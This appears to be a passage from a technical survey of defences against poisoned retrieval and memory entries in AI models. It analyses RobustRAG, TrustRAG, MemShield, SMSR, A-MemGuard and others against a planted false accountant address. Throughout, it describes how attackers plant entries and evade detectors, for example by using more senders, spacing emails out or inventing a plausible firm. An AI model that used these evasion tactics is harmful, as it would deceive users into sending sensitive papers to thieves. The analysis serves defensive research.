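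The theorem for RAGSentinel guarantees that it keeps exactly half of the fetched passages, rounded up, and that none of those are planted. The guarantee holds if fewer than half of the fetched passages are planted, the honest ones agree closely with each other, and every planted one stands clearly apart from them. For ten fetched passages, it covers one to four planted ones. The theorem does not show that real passages meet these conditions, and a defender who doesn't know which passages are planted cannot check whether they do.

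The conditions are demanding. Let $k$ be the number of fetched passages, $k'$ the number planted, and $\Delta_E$ the greatest distance between any two honest ones after the average has been subtracted. The theorem allows for an error in the estimated centre of

$$\eta_c=\frac{k}{k-2k'}\,\Delta_E$$

and requires the honest passages' own average to lie further than $\eta_c$ from zero. But subtracting the average makes all $k$ vectors sum to zero. With one planted passage at $z_p$, the honest average therefore lies only $\lVert z_p\rVert/(k-1)$ from zero, and the condition becomes:

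$$\lVert z_p\rVert>\frac{k(k-1)}{k-2}\,\Delta_E$$

For ten passages, the certificate applies only if the planted one is more than 11 times as far from the overall average as any two honest passages are from each other. For five, the factor is about 6.7. The honest passages must therefore almost coincide, although the filter often works when they do not.

Keeping at most half of the passages can also reduce accuracy when none are planted. In that setting, RAGSentinel lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 78% to 71% on Natural Questions, from 76% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 86% to 72% on MS-MARCO. The loss was smaller or absent with the other two models that Quan and colleagues tested.

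### Both rules on the accountant's address

Researchers built and tested all five defences on document collections, so the outcomes below are derived from the defences' rules, not from experiments on personal memory.

| Store | Drop the tightest group | Keep the majority group |
|---|---|---|
| A: no true record | No group on the subject, so the false address stays | Everything stays, or the only address goes, whether true or false |
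| B: one true record | GuardRAG drops nothing; TrustRAG might drop both addresses | Both addresses probably stay or go together |
| C: three true records | The true records are the likeliest to go | The false address may go, but so may a genuine new one |

In store A, the planted entry is the only one about the accountant's address, so no other entry resembles it. The attacker has no reason to add a second. Planting several passages helps in a large collection because they must outnumber the correct ones, but store A has no correct entries about the address. GuardRAG would find no group of three unless three of the other four entries happened to cover one subject, such as last year's tax return. In that case it would discard those three genuine entries and leave the planted one.

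TrustRAG's overlap step also suits long passages better than the short notes in a memory store. "The accountant's email address is X" and "The user is allergic to peanuts" share only "the" and "is", yet their ROUGE-L score is 0.33, above the threshold of 0.25. The step that protects unrelated clean passages would therefore protect fewer of these notes. The notes would probably still be safe, since two notes on such different subjects are unlikely to reach a cosine similarity of 0.85.

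Store B is riskier for TrustRAG because the true and false addresses are in nearly identical sentences. Embeddings reflect a text's subject much more than its truth, so the two entries would probably be close together, and their word overlap of about 0.77 would not protect them. TrustRAG might then discard both, leaving the assistant with no address. That is safer than sending tax papers to a thief, but the same would happen after a genuine change of address.

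With three true records, as in store C, dropping the tightest group can discard the true address and leave the false one. If all four entries form one group, as the nine Macungie passages did, GuardRAG discards them all. If it separates the entries by address, the three true records form the group and only the false address remains. If the true records are worded almost identically, GuardRAG's duplicate removal would leave just one of them, and with no group of three, it would keep both that record and the false address.

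A majority rule does better in store C if it groups entries by the address they give. The three true records would then form the majority, and the rule would remove the planted entry. If it groups entries only by subject, the planted entry stays with the true ones. RAGSentinel's certificate wouldn't apply, because the fifth entry is about something else, which puts the honest entries far apart. The rule also treats a real change like an attack. If the accountant had really moved, the three outdated records would form the same majority, and the assistant would keep writing to the old address.

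A majority rule does its greater harm when the user asks ordinary questions. Suppose he asks for his passport number, which he mentioned once, and the software fetches that entry and four others, perhaps three of them about a trip to Lisbon. TRIS might keep the Lisbon entries and discard the only one that answers the question. RAGSentinel would keep at most three of the five, so even if its ranking had nothing to do with the question, it would lose the passport number at least two times in five. Discarding half of the passages on a public subject usually leaves others that give the answer, but in a personal store the entry that stands apart is often the one the user needs. If the entries are so varied that no majority exists, TRIS keeps them all, so its grouping step has no effect.

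### Grouping by time and source

Grouping need not depend on what the texts say. Deshmukh, Das and Kiran (2026), in *MemShield*, a paper for a workshop at the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, group an agent's memory entries by when they arrived and where they came from. Each entry carries a writer, a time and a context tag, such as the session in which it was saved. For the $k$ entries fetched for a question, usually four, MemShield computes three features:

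- Temporal burst is the share of all pairs of entries that arrived within a set time of each other.
- Provenance overlap is 1 minus the number of different writers divided by the number of entries.
- Context overlap is the largest share of entries with the same tag.

Only temporal burst is calculated strictly over pairs, but the other two also measure what entries have in common. A small statistical model combines the three into a score between 0 and 1, and MemShield flags the whole batch if the score exceeds a threshold set from clean batches.

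In the paper's example, a user asks whether a vegan could eat a Reuben sandwich. One writer wrote three of the four fetched entries within four seconds in one session, each giving the answer yes. The fourth was an older, legitimate definition. Three of the six possible pairs of entries are close in time, so temporal burst is 0.50. With two writers among four entries, provenance overlap is also 0.50, and context overlap is 0.75. The combined score was 0.91, above the threshold of 0.78, so MemShield flagged the batch without using a language model.

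Deshmukh and colleagues tested 48 combinations of model, search encoder, question set and attack. The three features alone detected 99% of the poisoned batches, compared with 38% for a language model that judged each entry separately. The full system, which also has such a judge check the batches that the features don't flag, wrongly flagged 9.6% of clean batches on average. The detection rate was 73% with two planted entries, 93% with three, and 100% with four or more. The system does not cover single planted entries because, as the team notes, they give no signal between entries.

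If four entries come from four different writers, at four distant times and in four different contexts, MemShield's temporal burst and provenance overlap are both 0 and its context overlap is 0.25, the lowest values possible. A batch with one planted entry can have these same values, so it would score as clean as any batch can on these features.

In a personal store, the same features might even make harmless entries look more suspicious than planted ones. The user is the source of most entries and often states several facts in one conversation. If he describes a trip in one chat and the software later fetches three entries from that chat and an older entry that also came from him, temporal burst is 0.50, context overlap is 0.75 and provenance overlap is 0.75. The first two match the Reuben attack, and the third is higher, so with the same weights this harmless batch would score above the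 attack. A designer could raise the threshold to allow for such conversations, but that would also let through attacks that resemble them. If the older entry were the attacker's email instead, provenance overlap would fall to 0.50, so the planted entry would make the batch look less suspicious.

The method is more useful against an attacker who sends several messages, such as one email announcing that the accountant's firm is changing its mail system and another giving the false address. If both come from one sender within an hour, two of the three features could detect them. An attacker can avoid this by using more senders or taking more time. In tests by Deshmukh and colleagues, varying the writers lowered the detection rate to 73%, spreading out the arrival times lowered it to 87%, and defeating all three features at once lowered it to 47%. Their longest time window was six hours, so two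 emails sent a week apart would not count as a burst.

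## Letting entries vote

Grouping compares the texts of entries, while voting compares the answers the model gives after reading each entry separately. Because the model doesn't read the entries together, a confident false statement in one can't change how it treats the others, and a planted entry can spoil only the answer drawn from it.

### RobustRAG and its guarantee

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduced this scheme for document collections as RobustRAG, in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*. Their software divides the ten passages that a web search returns into groups, by default one passage each. The model answers the question from each group, or replies "I don't know" if it finds nothing relevant.

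Counting identical answers would not work well, because two passages can lead to the same answer in different words. RobustRAG therefore extracts the keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each keyword. Repeating a keyword within one answer does not raise its count. The software keeps a keyword if its count $c$ satisfies

$$c \ge \min(\alpha n, \beta)$$

where $n$ is the number of answers other than "I don't know", and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are settings that the designer chooses. The model then writes the final answer from the remaining keywords, without seeing the passages again. The term $\alpha n$ lowers the threshold when few passages answer the question, since a fixed threshold might then remove every keyword.

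The guarantee is easiest to follow for multiple-choice questions, where the software simply counts votes. Suppose the attacker can place $k'$ passages among the $k$ fetched ones, with any wording he likes, and knows exactly how the defence works. His passages push out the $k'$ lowest-ranked honest ones. Let $V_1$ and $V_2$ be the votes for the leading answer and the runner-up among the honest passages that remain. The attacker cannot change the result if

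$$V_1 - V_2 > k'$$

because each planted passage adds at most one vote to the runner-up. For keywords, the proof works through every set of keywords that the attacker could cause to survive, runs the model on each set and takes the worst answer.

Xiang and colleagues proved that, with one planted passage among ten, RobustRAG would answer 69–71% of multiple-choice questions and 26–38% of short-answer questions correctly, whatever the attacker wrote. Real attacks of the same size succeeded at most 15% of the time, compared with 37–100% without the defence. Without an attack, the defence hardly changed accuracy on the question sets, except in one configuration that lost seven points. When five of the ten passages were planted, the share of questions that RobustRAG could be proved to answer correctly fell to zero.

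Xiang and colleagues state that their method needs useful honest passages to outnumber planted ones, since otherwise even a person could not find the right answer from the passages alone. Honest passages on other subjects do not count as useful. The requirement is mild for a web search on a public subject, but store A has no useful honest entry and store B has one.

### The vote on the accountant's address

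If the five fetched entries vote on the accountant's address, those about other matters abstain. The address in the latest email is marked "new" in the table whether it belongs to the accountant or to an attacker, because the votes are the same in both cases.

| Store | Votes for the old address | Votes for the new address | Abstentions | Choice if most votes win | Choice if two entries must agree |
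|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 4 | New | None |
| B | 1 | 1 | 3 | Tie | None |
| C | 3 | 1 | 1 | Old | Old |

In store A, the planted address wins 1 to 0. RobustRAG would keep it, since with one answer and $\alpha = 0.2$ (the setting for short answers), the threshold is 0.2.

In store B, RobustRAG would keep both addresses and pass them to the model in alphabetical order. The model would no longer see when each entry arrived or who supplied it, so it would have little basis for choosing. A designer could add a rule for ties, but preferring the newer entry helps the attacker, and preferring the older one blocks genuine changes.

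Voting was designed for cases like store C, where the old address wins by 3 to 1. The guarantee also applies, because the lead among the honest entries is 3 and the attacker has planted one entry. But RobustRAG's default settings would still let the false address through. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and at most five answers, the threshold never exceeds 1, so the software removes nothing. Stores this small need a higher $\alpha$. With 0.4, which Xiang and colleagues used for writing biographies, the threshold in store C would be 1.6 and the software would remove the false address.

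A genuine new address also loses 3 to 1, as it would under a majority grouping rule. The guarantee that no single entry can overturn the result makes this worse, because it applies even when that entry is true. Further emails from the new address may not help, because it can receive at most two votes as long as the three old records remain among the five fetched entries. The user would have to delete the old records, or the software would have to retire them.

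A designer worried about store A might require two agreeing entries before the assistant uses a fact. This is the same as the earlier rule of rejecting every uncorroborated entry. It blocks the planted address, but also every other fact that appears only once, so the user would have to tell the assistant everything twice. An attacker could get past the rule by sending another email, and if he adds enough false entries to form the majority, he defeats any of these rules.

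Reading entries separately also prevents the model from combining them. One entry may say that the user's accountant is Mr Lee, and another may give Mr Lee's address without mentioning his profession. Neither entry alone gives the accountant's address, so the model would abstain on both. Xiang and colleagues leave questions that need several passages to future work. Larger groups would put some related entries together, but they also reduce the number of votes, and a single group of five is the same as having no defence.

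For longer texts, RobustRAG can combine the readings as the model writes. At each step, the model predicts the next token (a word or part of one) from each passage separately, and the software adds up the probabilities. If the best token leads the runner-up by more than a threshold $\eta$, the software uses it; otherwise it uses the token the model would choose without any passage. This fallback works for a biography, where the rest of the sentence often suggests the next word, but it would be harmful for an email address. If only one entry contributes, its lead cannot exceed 1, so with $\eta = 1$, one of the settings for biographies, the model would have to guess the whole address even if the entry was true. Xiang and colleagues set $\eta$ to 0 for short answers, which allows the software to use the best token from a single entry.

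### Voting with random subsets of memory

RobustRAG ignores abstentions, so a single entry can decide the answer. *SMSR* (Signed Memory with Smoothed Retrieval) counts them. Tarun Sharma, an independent researcher, designed it in 2026 for assistants that add to their memory as they work.

One component of the system protects against attackers who write directly to the database. When the server saves an entry, it uses a secret key to compute a cryptographic tag from the text, the session and the time. At retrieval, the software discards entries without a valid tag. In Sharma's tests, this reduced the attack success rate from 93–100% to 0% for attackers who could not produce a tag. This check would not stop the email about the accountant, because the assistant itself saves the false address and the server tags it like any other entry.

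The voting component handles entries that have valid tags. It works as follows:

1. The software fetches up to 20 entries for the question.
2. It draws five of them at random, and the model answers from those five.
3. It repeats the draw until it has five answers.
4. A language model acting as judge labels each answer correct, malicious or neither.
5. The software returns an answer that carries the most common label.

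Suppose $t'$ of the $m$ candidates are planted and each draw takes $k$ of them. The probability that a draw contains no planted entry follows from the hypergeometric distribution, which describes drawing without replacement:

$$p_{\text{clean}}=\binom{m-t'}{k}\Big/\binom{m}{k}$$

In the worst case, the model gives the attacker's answer whenever a draw contains a planted entry. The attacker then wins if at least half of the $r$ draws, rounded up, contain one. The probability of this is

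$$\delta=\sum_{i=\lceil r/2\rceil}^{r}\binom{r}{i}(1-p_{\text{clean}})^i\,p_{\text{clean}}^{\,r-i}$$

If one of 20 candidate entries is planted, a draw of five entries contains it 25% of the time. The bound is 10.4%, the probability that at least three of five draws contain it. The proof assumes that the attacker needs three of the five verdicts, but the algorithm picks the most common of three labels. The verdicts could split 2–2–1, so the bound strictly holds only if ties go against the attacker.

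Sharma tested the bound with 15 invented scenarios about company policy, such as which expenses need approval. He ran each scenario 30 times, using Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, both to answer and to judge. He used the same procedure with two store sizes:

| | Smaller store | Larger store |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate entries | 10 | 20 |
| Planted entries | 1 | 1 |
| Candidates for each draw | 11 | 20 |
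| Chance that a draw includes the planted entry | 45% | 25% |
| Bound on attack success | 41.5% | 10.4% |
| Measured attack success | 37.8% | 8.0% |

The difference between 37.8% and 8.0% comes from the number of stored entries, because the draws, models and scenarios were the same. Sharma describes the larger store as production-scale, although the ChatGPT accounts that Dash, Wu and colleagues examined held about 32 entries each. Storing more than 20 entries would not reduce the bound further unless the software also fetched more of them. To keep the bound at or below 10%, it would have to fetch 39 candidates against two planted entries and 57 against three. Many personal stores have fewer entries than that. In the smaller store, two planted entries succeeded 80.0% of the time and three 92.7%.

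He also ran a more realistic attack on the larger store, in which the attacker only talked to the assistant and the assistant wrote the false entry itself. The entry reached the candidate pool in all 150 trials, and SMSR reduced the attack success rate from 65.3% to 5.3%. Emails enter memory in a similar way, but the test does not show whether the assistant could answer from an honest entry that stands alone.

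### What random draws do to facts recorded once

The extra entries in the larger store protect the user even if they have nothing to do with the question, because they make it less likely that the model reads the planted entry. But they also make it less likely that the model reads a true entry that appears only once, so the bound on the attacker's success also limits how often the user gets an answer that depends on such an entry. Suppose the user's passport number is in one of 20 candidates. Each draw includes it 25% of the time, so three or more of five draws include it only 10.4% of the time. The assistant would fail to give the number in about nine cases out of ten.

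The same calculation for the accountant's address, again with 20 candidates, gives these probabilities for a single draw:

| Store | Only true records | Only the planted entry | Both | No address |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 25% | 0% | 75% |
| B | 20% | 20% | 5% | 55% |
| C | 47% | 12% | 13% | 28% |

In stores A and B, the assistant would usually say that it did not know the address. This is safe under attack, but the assistant would give the same answer if the new address were genuine. In store C, the true address has an advantage, but there is just a 44% chance that at least three of the five draws would contain only true records.

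In Sharma's tests without an attack, SMSR answered 85% of questions correctly, compared with 90% for an undefended assistant. By the calculation above, SMSR would have answered only about half correctly if each answer had been in just one of the ten legitimate entries, because a draw would have included that entry half the time. Either most answers must have been in several entries, or the model could answer many questions without them. The paper doesn't report accuracy by the number of entries that support an answer, which is what matters for a personal store.

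The way the software counts answers also matters. If it compares them as exact strings, two draws that contain the planted entry may produce the same false sentence while the other three express ignorance in three different ways. The false answer then wins with two votes, since each of the others has one. Sharma calls this the consistent minority effect. On one run of the 15 scenarios, the attack succeeded 93.3% of the time when he counted identical strings and 13.3% when he counted labels on the same answers. The 13.3% was unusually low, since the rate rose to 37.8% over 30 repetitions, and he did not repeat the string count. In store A with 20 candidates, the planted entry would appear in at least two of five draws 37% of the time, so exact matching would make the attack more than three times as likely to succeed as the 10.4% bound allows.

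Labels avoid this problem, but they require a judge that can recognise a malicious answer. Each test scenario specified the correct answer and the attacker's answer in advance. Nobody could supply these for a question about a real user's accountant, and a judge given only the question and an email address can't tell whether the address is right. A workable substitute would be to group answers by the address they give, with every version of "I don't know" in one group. This would fix the wording problem but not the problem with facts recorded only once.

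### The proof that content filters cannot certify

Sharma also proves that no filter can guarantee protection if it judges an entry by the question and the entry's content, without evidence of where the entry came from. The proof covers deterministic filters, which always make the same decision about the same entry. It assumes that for any question there is a fluent text whose embedding is close enough to the question's for the software to fetch it. The attacker writes such a text and adds a false claim. In a long text, one added claim barely changes the embedding, so the entry still looks relevant and the filter admits it.

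The proof must also assume that the filter accepts honest entries, because a filter that rejects every entry never admits a planted one. With this condition, the argument resembles the earlier one from Bayes' rule.

Sharma concludes that the software needs evidence of origin when it writes an entry. This conclusion goes further than the theorem, which does not cover voting. RobustRAG's guarantee and the bound for SMSR's random draws depend on limiting the number of planted entries, and neither uses an entry's origin. A defence therefore needs either evidence of origin or a reliable limit on how many entries an attacker can plant. In store A, a vote cannot find the true address even if the attacker can plant only one entry, because the store has no true record.

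### Comparing lines of reasoning

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A-MemGuard*, proposed a vote that compares how the model reaches each answer. It is designed for agents that learn from past tasks, where a planted entry may look plausible until the model applies it to a particular case. For each question, the software does the following:

1. It fetches several entries, normally four.
2. For each entry, the model writes out how the entry bears on the question and condenses this into a chain of things and relations, such as "accountant → has address → X". This chain is the entry's reasoning path.
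3. The software gives each path a divergence score, which measures how far it departs from the others, and discards entries whose score exceeds a threshold.
4. It saves each rejected path as a "lesson" in a separate memory. Before the agent acts, the software compares its plan with the stored lessons and, if it finds a similar one, has the model revise the plan.

In the main version, a language model reads all the paths and marks each one as consistent or inconsistent with the question and the other paths, without using a numerical threshold. It also judges whether each path is safe. Wei and colleagues also tried two numerical versions. When they scored each path by its distance from the average embedding, the attack succeeded at least 72% of the time at every threshold they tried. A clustering method reduced the attack's success rate to 19% at best, but the agent then completed only 42%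 of normal tasks.

They tested the main version against AgentPoison, an attack that plants entries which the software fetches whenever a trigger phrase appears in the question. The ranges cover two models and two retrieval methods:

| Test | Measure | No defence | A-MemGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent (patient records) | Attack success at retrieval | 100% | 0–2% |
| EHRAgent (patient records) | End-to-end attack success | 100% | 6–36% |
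| StrategyQA (general knowledge) | Attack success at retrieval | 20–38% | 0–18% |
| StrategyQA (general knowledge) | End-to-end attack success | 28–54% | 18–43% |

The abstract of *A-MemGuard*, an ICML 2026 poster, reports a reduction in attack success of over 95%. That figure fits the retrieval stage of the patient-record test, but the end-to-end reduction was 64–94% on patient records and only 11–36% on StrategyQA. When there was no attack, the defense changed the agent's accuracy by +1 to –12 percentage points on patient records and raised it in three of the four configurations on StrategyQA.

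Wei and colleagues also tested an attack on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. The attacker only asks the agent questions, but adds instructions that lead it to save faulty reasoning about its own answers. A-MemGuard reduced the average attack success rate from 67% to 26% with GPT-4o-mini and from 63% to 23% with Llama 3.1 8B. The reduction varied a lot with the trigger word. With GPT-4o-mini, attacks triggered by "patient" still succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 80% without the defence.

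One example from the paper shows how the vote can discard harmless entries. The question was what is essential to the security of a society, and the right answer was identity. One of the four fetched entries contained the attacker's instruction to replace the answer with another letter. The judge rejected that entry, along with a harmless one about sovereignty that did not directly answer the question. The agent still had two good entries, but in a personal store the harmless entry might have been the only useful record.

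The number of fetched entries made a large difference. Wei and colleagues varied it on the patient-record task with a Llama model:

| Entries fetched | End-to-end attack success | Accuracy on normal tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42.13% | 46.80% |
| 4 | 36.17% | 63.82% |
| 6 | 27.65% | 64.81% |
| 8 | 4.25% | 65.95% |

They conclude that more entries create a stronger consensus, which is plausible for patient records, where an agent solves many similar problems and each extra entry may show the same method. In a personal store, fetching eight entries instead of two would probably add notes on a dentist and a parking space, which do not help check the accountant's address. The table shows the benefit of more comparable entries, but fetching more entries adds comparable ones only if the store contains them.

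### Whether facts have reasoning paths

In A-MemGuard, the model constructs each reasoning path when the user asks a question rather than relying on stored reasoning, and it can construct one from a plain fact, as the accountant's address shows. Torres and colleagues' objection to A-MemGuard, that stores of facts contain no lines of reasoning to compare, is therefore wrong if taken literally. But a path is useful for comparison only if other entries lead to paths about the same thing, so the objection is right about facts that appear once.

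In store A, only the planted entry leads to a path with an address, so the judge would have to compare it with four paths about other subjects. Since the judge is prompted to assess whether each path is consistent with the question, the planted one might well look best. *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on what agents learn, uses an adapted version of A-MemGuard that makes this gap explicit. With only one record, consensus is undefined, and the software skips the check without treating the record as safe. This reports the result honestly, but the assistant still has to decide whether to use the address.

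In store C, three paths lead to the old address and one to the new one, so A-MemGuard has enough to compare and would probably reject the attacker's address. So the objection fails for facts that several entries record. However, the check would probably reject a genuine new address too, and the software would then save the path to it in the lesson memory as an error to avoid. If the assistant later planned to write to that address, the lesson would prompt it to reconsider, even if the user had confirmed the change in the meantime.

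Repeated tasks suit the method better. One of Torres and colleagues' emails tells the assistant to copy an outside address on every proposal to a certain client. If the assistant has sent that client ten proposals without copying the address, it may have ten comparable records, and a planted record of the new procedure would stand out. ExpeL is the only one of the five agent designs in their experiments that stores past action plans, so it would be the natural place to try A-MemGuard. A genuine change of procedure would still be outvoted until enough new examples accumulated.

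Even when records are comparable, the check can be imprecise. In *MAFIA*, A-MemGuard raised many false alarms on medical records. *The Misattribution Gap* (2026) reports a worse result on a very small sample, in which A-MemGuard blocked eight of ten harmless entries and detected seven of 14 poisoned ones. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) reports that A-MemGuard works when an attacker plants few entries, as in the accountant example, but that result concerns forged reasoning, not false facts.

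Sharma's comparison on company policies doesn't show how well voting works on facts, because his version of A-MemGuard has no reasoning paths and no vote among entries. It compares the model's answer from memory with its answer without memory and uses the latter when they differ. This version had a 3.8% attack success rate, against 8.0% for SMSR.

None of these experiments used a store about one person in which most facts appear once. Xiang and colleagues used web searches, Sharma used company policies, and Wei and colleagues used patient records, exam questions and general knowledge. The experiments also didn't test whether a voting defence can tell a genuine change from a false one with the same wording.

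Most of the material for such a test already exists. Torres and colleagues built a simulated working week that includes legitimate changes, such as extended deadlines, and they test whether an agent remembers the updated facts. A researcher could pair each genuine change with a false one, vary the number of earlier records from none to three, and report how often the defence accepts each kind of change. With no earlier records, the argument from Bayes' rule predicts that the two acceptance rates will be equal under every voting rule, unless the wording of the messages reveals the attacker.

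## Comparing entries with what the model already knows

Grouping and voting compare retrieved passages with one another. But a language model can also answer many questions from its training, and an attacker who plants a passage cannot change that answer. The model's own answer can therefore help counter a single planted passage, which grouping mostly misses.

### Astute RAG

In *Astute RAG*, Wang, Wan and colleagues (2024) built an early method of this kind, mainly to cope with bad search results. They compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to 1,000 questions with and without ten web passages fetched for each question. The two answers conflicted in 19.2% of cases. When one of the conflicting answers was right, it was the model's own 47.4% of the time, so neither source deserved automatic preference.

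In Astute RAG, the model first writes a short passage from memory, or none if it has no reliable information. The software labels each text as the model's own memory or as external. The model then sorts the texts into groups that agree, drops the irrelevant ones, proposes an answer from each group and picks the most reliable answer. It is told to consider where the texts came from and how many agree. This method chose the right answer in about 80% of the conflicts.

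The model's own passage can also be wrong. When asked who plays David in *Alvin and the Chipmunks*, the model wrote Zachary Levi, while four web passages named Jason Lee. It gave Lee's group 95% confidence and its own 25%, and correctly answered Jason Lee.

How much the model can contribute depends on the subject. Without any passages, Claude correctly answered 82.0% of the questions in TriviaQA but only 29.8% of those in PopQA, which includes many little-known subjects. Adding passages in the ordinary way lowered accuracy on TriviaQA to 76.7% and raised it on PopQA to 36.0%.

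### TrustRAG's second stage

TrustRAG, whose grouping stage deliberately lets a lone planted passage through, relies on a similar procedure to catch it:

1. The model answers the question from memory in fewer than 50 words. If it is unsure, the prompt tells it to state "I don't know".
2. The model consolidates this text with the remaining passages. It leaves out irrelevant or conflicting ones and gives priority to the most consistent. The prompt also tells it to exclude passages that give a specific answer without context, or that seem to instruct the system how to answer.
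3. The model receives the consolidated information and its own text, with a warning that the external information may not be trustworthy, and gives the best answer it can.

The second step therefore compares passages with the model's knowledge and also looks for manipulative text, which requires no knowledge of the answer. Zhou and colleagues separated the two by running the system without the model's own text. The table gives the attack success rates for Llama 3.1 8B with one planted passage per question and five passages fetched. The last row gives the model's accuracy without any passages.

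| | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 73% | 81% | 70% |
| Grouping alone | 50% | 47% | 47% |
| Both stages, without the model's own text | 34% | 32% | 35% |
| Both stages | 9% | 18% | 11% |
| *Accuracy without passages* | *70%* | *38%* | *75%* |

The second stage cut attack success by 41 points on Natural Questions, 29 on HotpotQA and 36 on MS-MARCO. Adding the model's own text accounted for 25, 14 and 24 of those points, or about half to two thirds of the reduction. The rest came from the other instructions and from comparing the passages with each other.

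The effect of the first stage, grouping, is harder to explain. It discards very few lone planted passages, yet attack success fell by 23 to 34 points when it ran alone. Some other difference between the two set-ups, such as the prompt, may account for part of this drop. Grouping also seems to matter less once the second stage is in place. Without grouping, the rest of TrustRAG held attack success to 18% on Natural Questions, 34% on HotpotQA and 11% on MS-MARCO, the same as the full system on MS-MARCO.

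### How the protection depends on model knowledge

The model's own text helped least on HotpotQA, where the model knew the fewest answers. A simple calculation accounts for most of the difference. Let $\kappa$ be the share of questions that the model answers correctly without passages, and let $a_0$ be the attack success rate when the defence runs without the model's own text. Suppose that this text defeats the attack whenever the model knows the answer and has no effect otherwise, and that attacks are equally likely to succeed on known and unknown questions. The attack success rate with the text is then

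$$a = (1-\kappa)\,a_0$$

The formula predicts rates of 10% on Natural Questions, 20% on HotpotQA and 9% on MS-MARCO. The measured rates were 9%, 18% and 11%. The formula is not from the paper, and three question sets are too few to confirm it, but the match is close enough to suggest that the protection is roughly proportional to how much the model knows.

For a private person's email address, $\kappa$ is practically zero, so $a$ equals $a_0$ and the model's own text adds nothing. The value of $a_0$ would probably also be higher than the 32–35% in these tests, where other passages could supply the true answer and the prompt was written to recognise the attack that produced the planted text. Store A has no other record of the address, and a courteous email contains no instruction on how to answer.

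### The accountant's address

When the user asks the assistant to send the tax papers, TrustRAG would first prompt the model for the accountant's address from its own knowledge. The right reply is "I don't know". In store A, the consolidation step then has the planted entry and four entries on other matters. The model would drop those four as irrelevant, and nothing would conflict with the planted entry. In the last step, the model is told that external information may be untrustworthy, but it has no other address and the prompt asks for the best possible answer, so it would probably use the attacker's address.

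The model could also refuse, because TrustRAG's prompt excludes texts that contain specific answers without context. In a document collection, this rule targets passages written to force one answer, but entries in a memory store are normally bare statements such as "The accountant's email address is X". A model that followed the rule strictly would reject the planted address, the true address and the user's passport number, while one that read it more loosely would admit all three.

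When a store holds more records, the model still does not know the address and has to decide from the entries alone. In store B, one entry supports each address, so the instruction to prefer the most consistent information does not determine which to choose. In store C, the model would probably choose the old address, as a majority vote would, whether or not it is outdated. The last filter in TRIS, by Bin Munir and colleagues, has an explicit rule for such cases and keeps any passage that the model cannot judge.

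All of this assumes that the model declines to guess when it lacks the information, which it doesn't always do. When Astute RAG allowed Claude to write at most one passage from its own knowledge, Claude wrote one for 69% of questions, although it answered only 54.5% correctly without retrieval. It therefore wrote a passage for at least 14% of the questions despite answering them incorrectly without retrieval. A model asked for an accountant's address might similarly guess one from his name and firm. The guess could conflict with the true address as easily as with the false one, so a conflict would be little help in identifying which entry an attacker had planted.

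If the accountant works for a large firm, the model may have learned the firm's web domain in training. It can then compare the new address with that domain, for example when another entry names the firm. An attacker can get around this check by writing that the accountant has left the firm.

### How models treat text about unfamiliar subjects

Models rarely compare an entry with what they already know on their own, so software has to force the comparison. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested five models on 450 PopQA questions, such as who directed a certain film, with a single sentence giving a wrong answer placed before each question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the false sentence 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. Four of the five models followed it at least 94% of the time even for the best-known third of the subjects.

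The models followed a false sentence less often if they had already answered the question. When Jeripity Venkata showed them their own earlier answer and then the contradicting sentence, Claude followed the sentence 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%. The subject's fame now made a difference for all five models. Llama 4 Maverick followed the sentence for 84.6% of the least-known third of subjects and 53.8% of the best-known third. Telling a model to use its own knowledge had a larger effect. It reduced the share of false sentences followed to between 6% and 71%, depending on the model.

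These results support the design of TrustRAG, which has the model answer before it reads the passages. They are less encouraging for personal memory. Most of the questions were about creative works, and even the most obscure subjects had at least 27 Wikipedia page views a month, so a private accountant is far more obscure than any subject tested. The model has no prior knowledge of him to weigh against an entry, so instructing it to use its own knowledge would not help.

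Tests with invented names come closer to his situation. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) measured how much a supplied text influenced models' answers to questions about real and made-up entities, such as what a place's official language is. The text influenced larger models less when the entity was real. The smallest model showed no significant difference, perhaps because it had too little information about either kind.

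*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), which summarises a conference keynote, reports that a fact's changeability predicts a model's resistance to persuasion better than its popularity does. Models were harder to persuade about facts that change or that people dispute. This doesn't justify expecting the same resistance for an email address, which can also change, because the effect concerns facts on which the training data contain competing versions. Jeripity Venkata did not find the effect in his own sample, where most facts are stable.

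### What general knowledge can still judge

A model may have no information about a particular accountant, but its training covers a good deal about accountants, email and fraud. It can use this to judge whether an entry is plausible, even when it cannot determine if the entry is true.

| Entry | What a model might know | Likely value as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The user has 15 Spotify playlists | Almost any number is possible | None |
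| The accountant now uses a free email service | Some small practices do | Weak |
| The accountant's address is at a domain one letter different from a well-known firm's | Fraudsters often register such domains | Strong |
| Always copy an outside address on proposals to a client | Few companies would want this | Moderate |
| The user wants all login checks skipped | Hardly anyone asks for this | Strong |

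The last two entries set standing rules, which a model can judge by what they would permit. But if an attacker registers an ordinary-looking domain for a fictitious small practice, the model has almost no prior knowledge to compare the entry with.

*Task Matters* (2025) found that models kept to their own knowledge more often when the conflicting text was less plausible, but this may again depend on having an answer to fall back on. *When to Trust Context* (2025) tested texts with false answers increasingly far from the true one. The model soon rejected the text when it knew the answer well, but when it knew the answer weakly or not at all, it still agreed with the text more than 70% of the time, even when the error was extreme. An assistant should therefore not be relied on to notice an odd entry while it is doing a task. A separate step that checks only whether the entry is plausible or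 risky might do better, although PromptArmor, which is a step of this kind, missed most of the polite GhostWriter messages.

### Trust scores for memory entries

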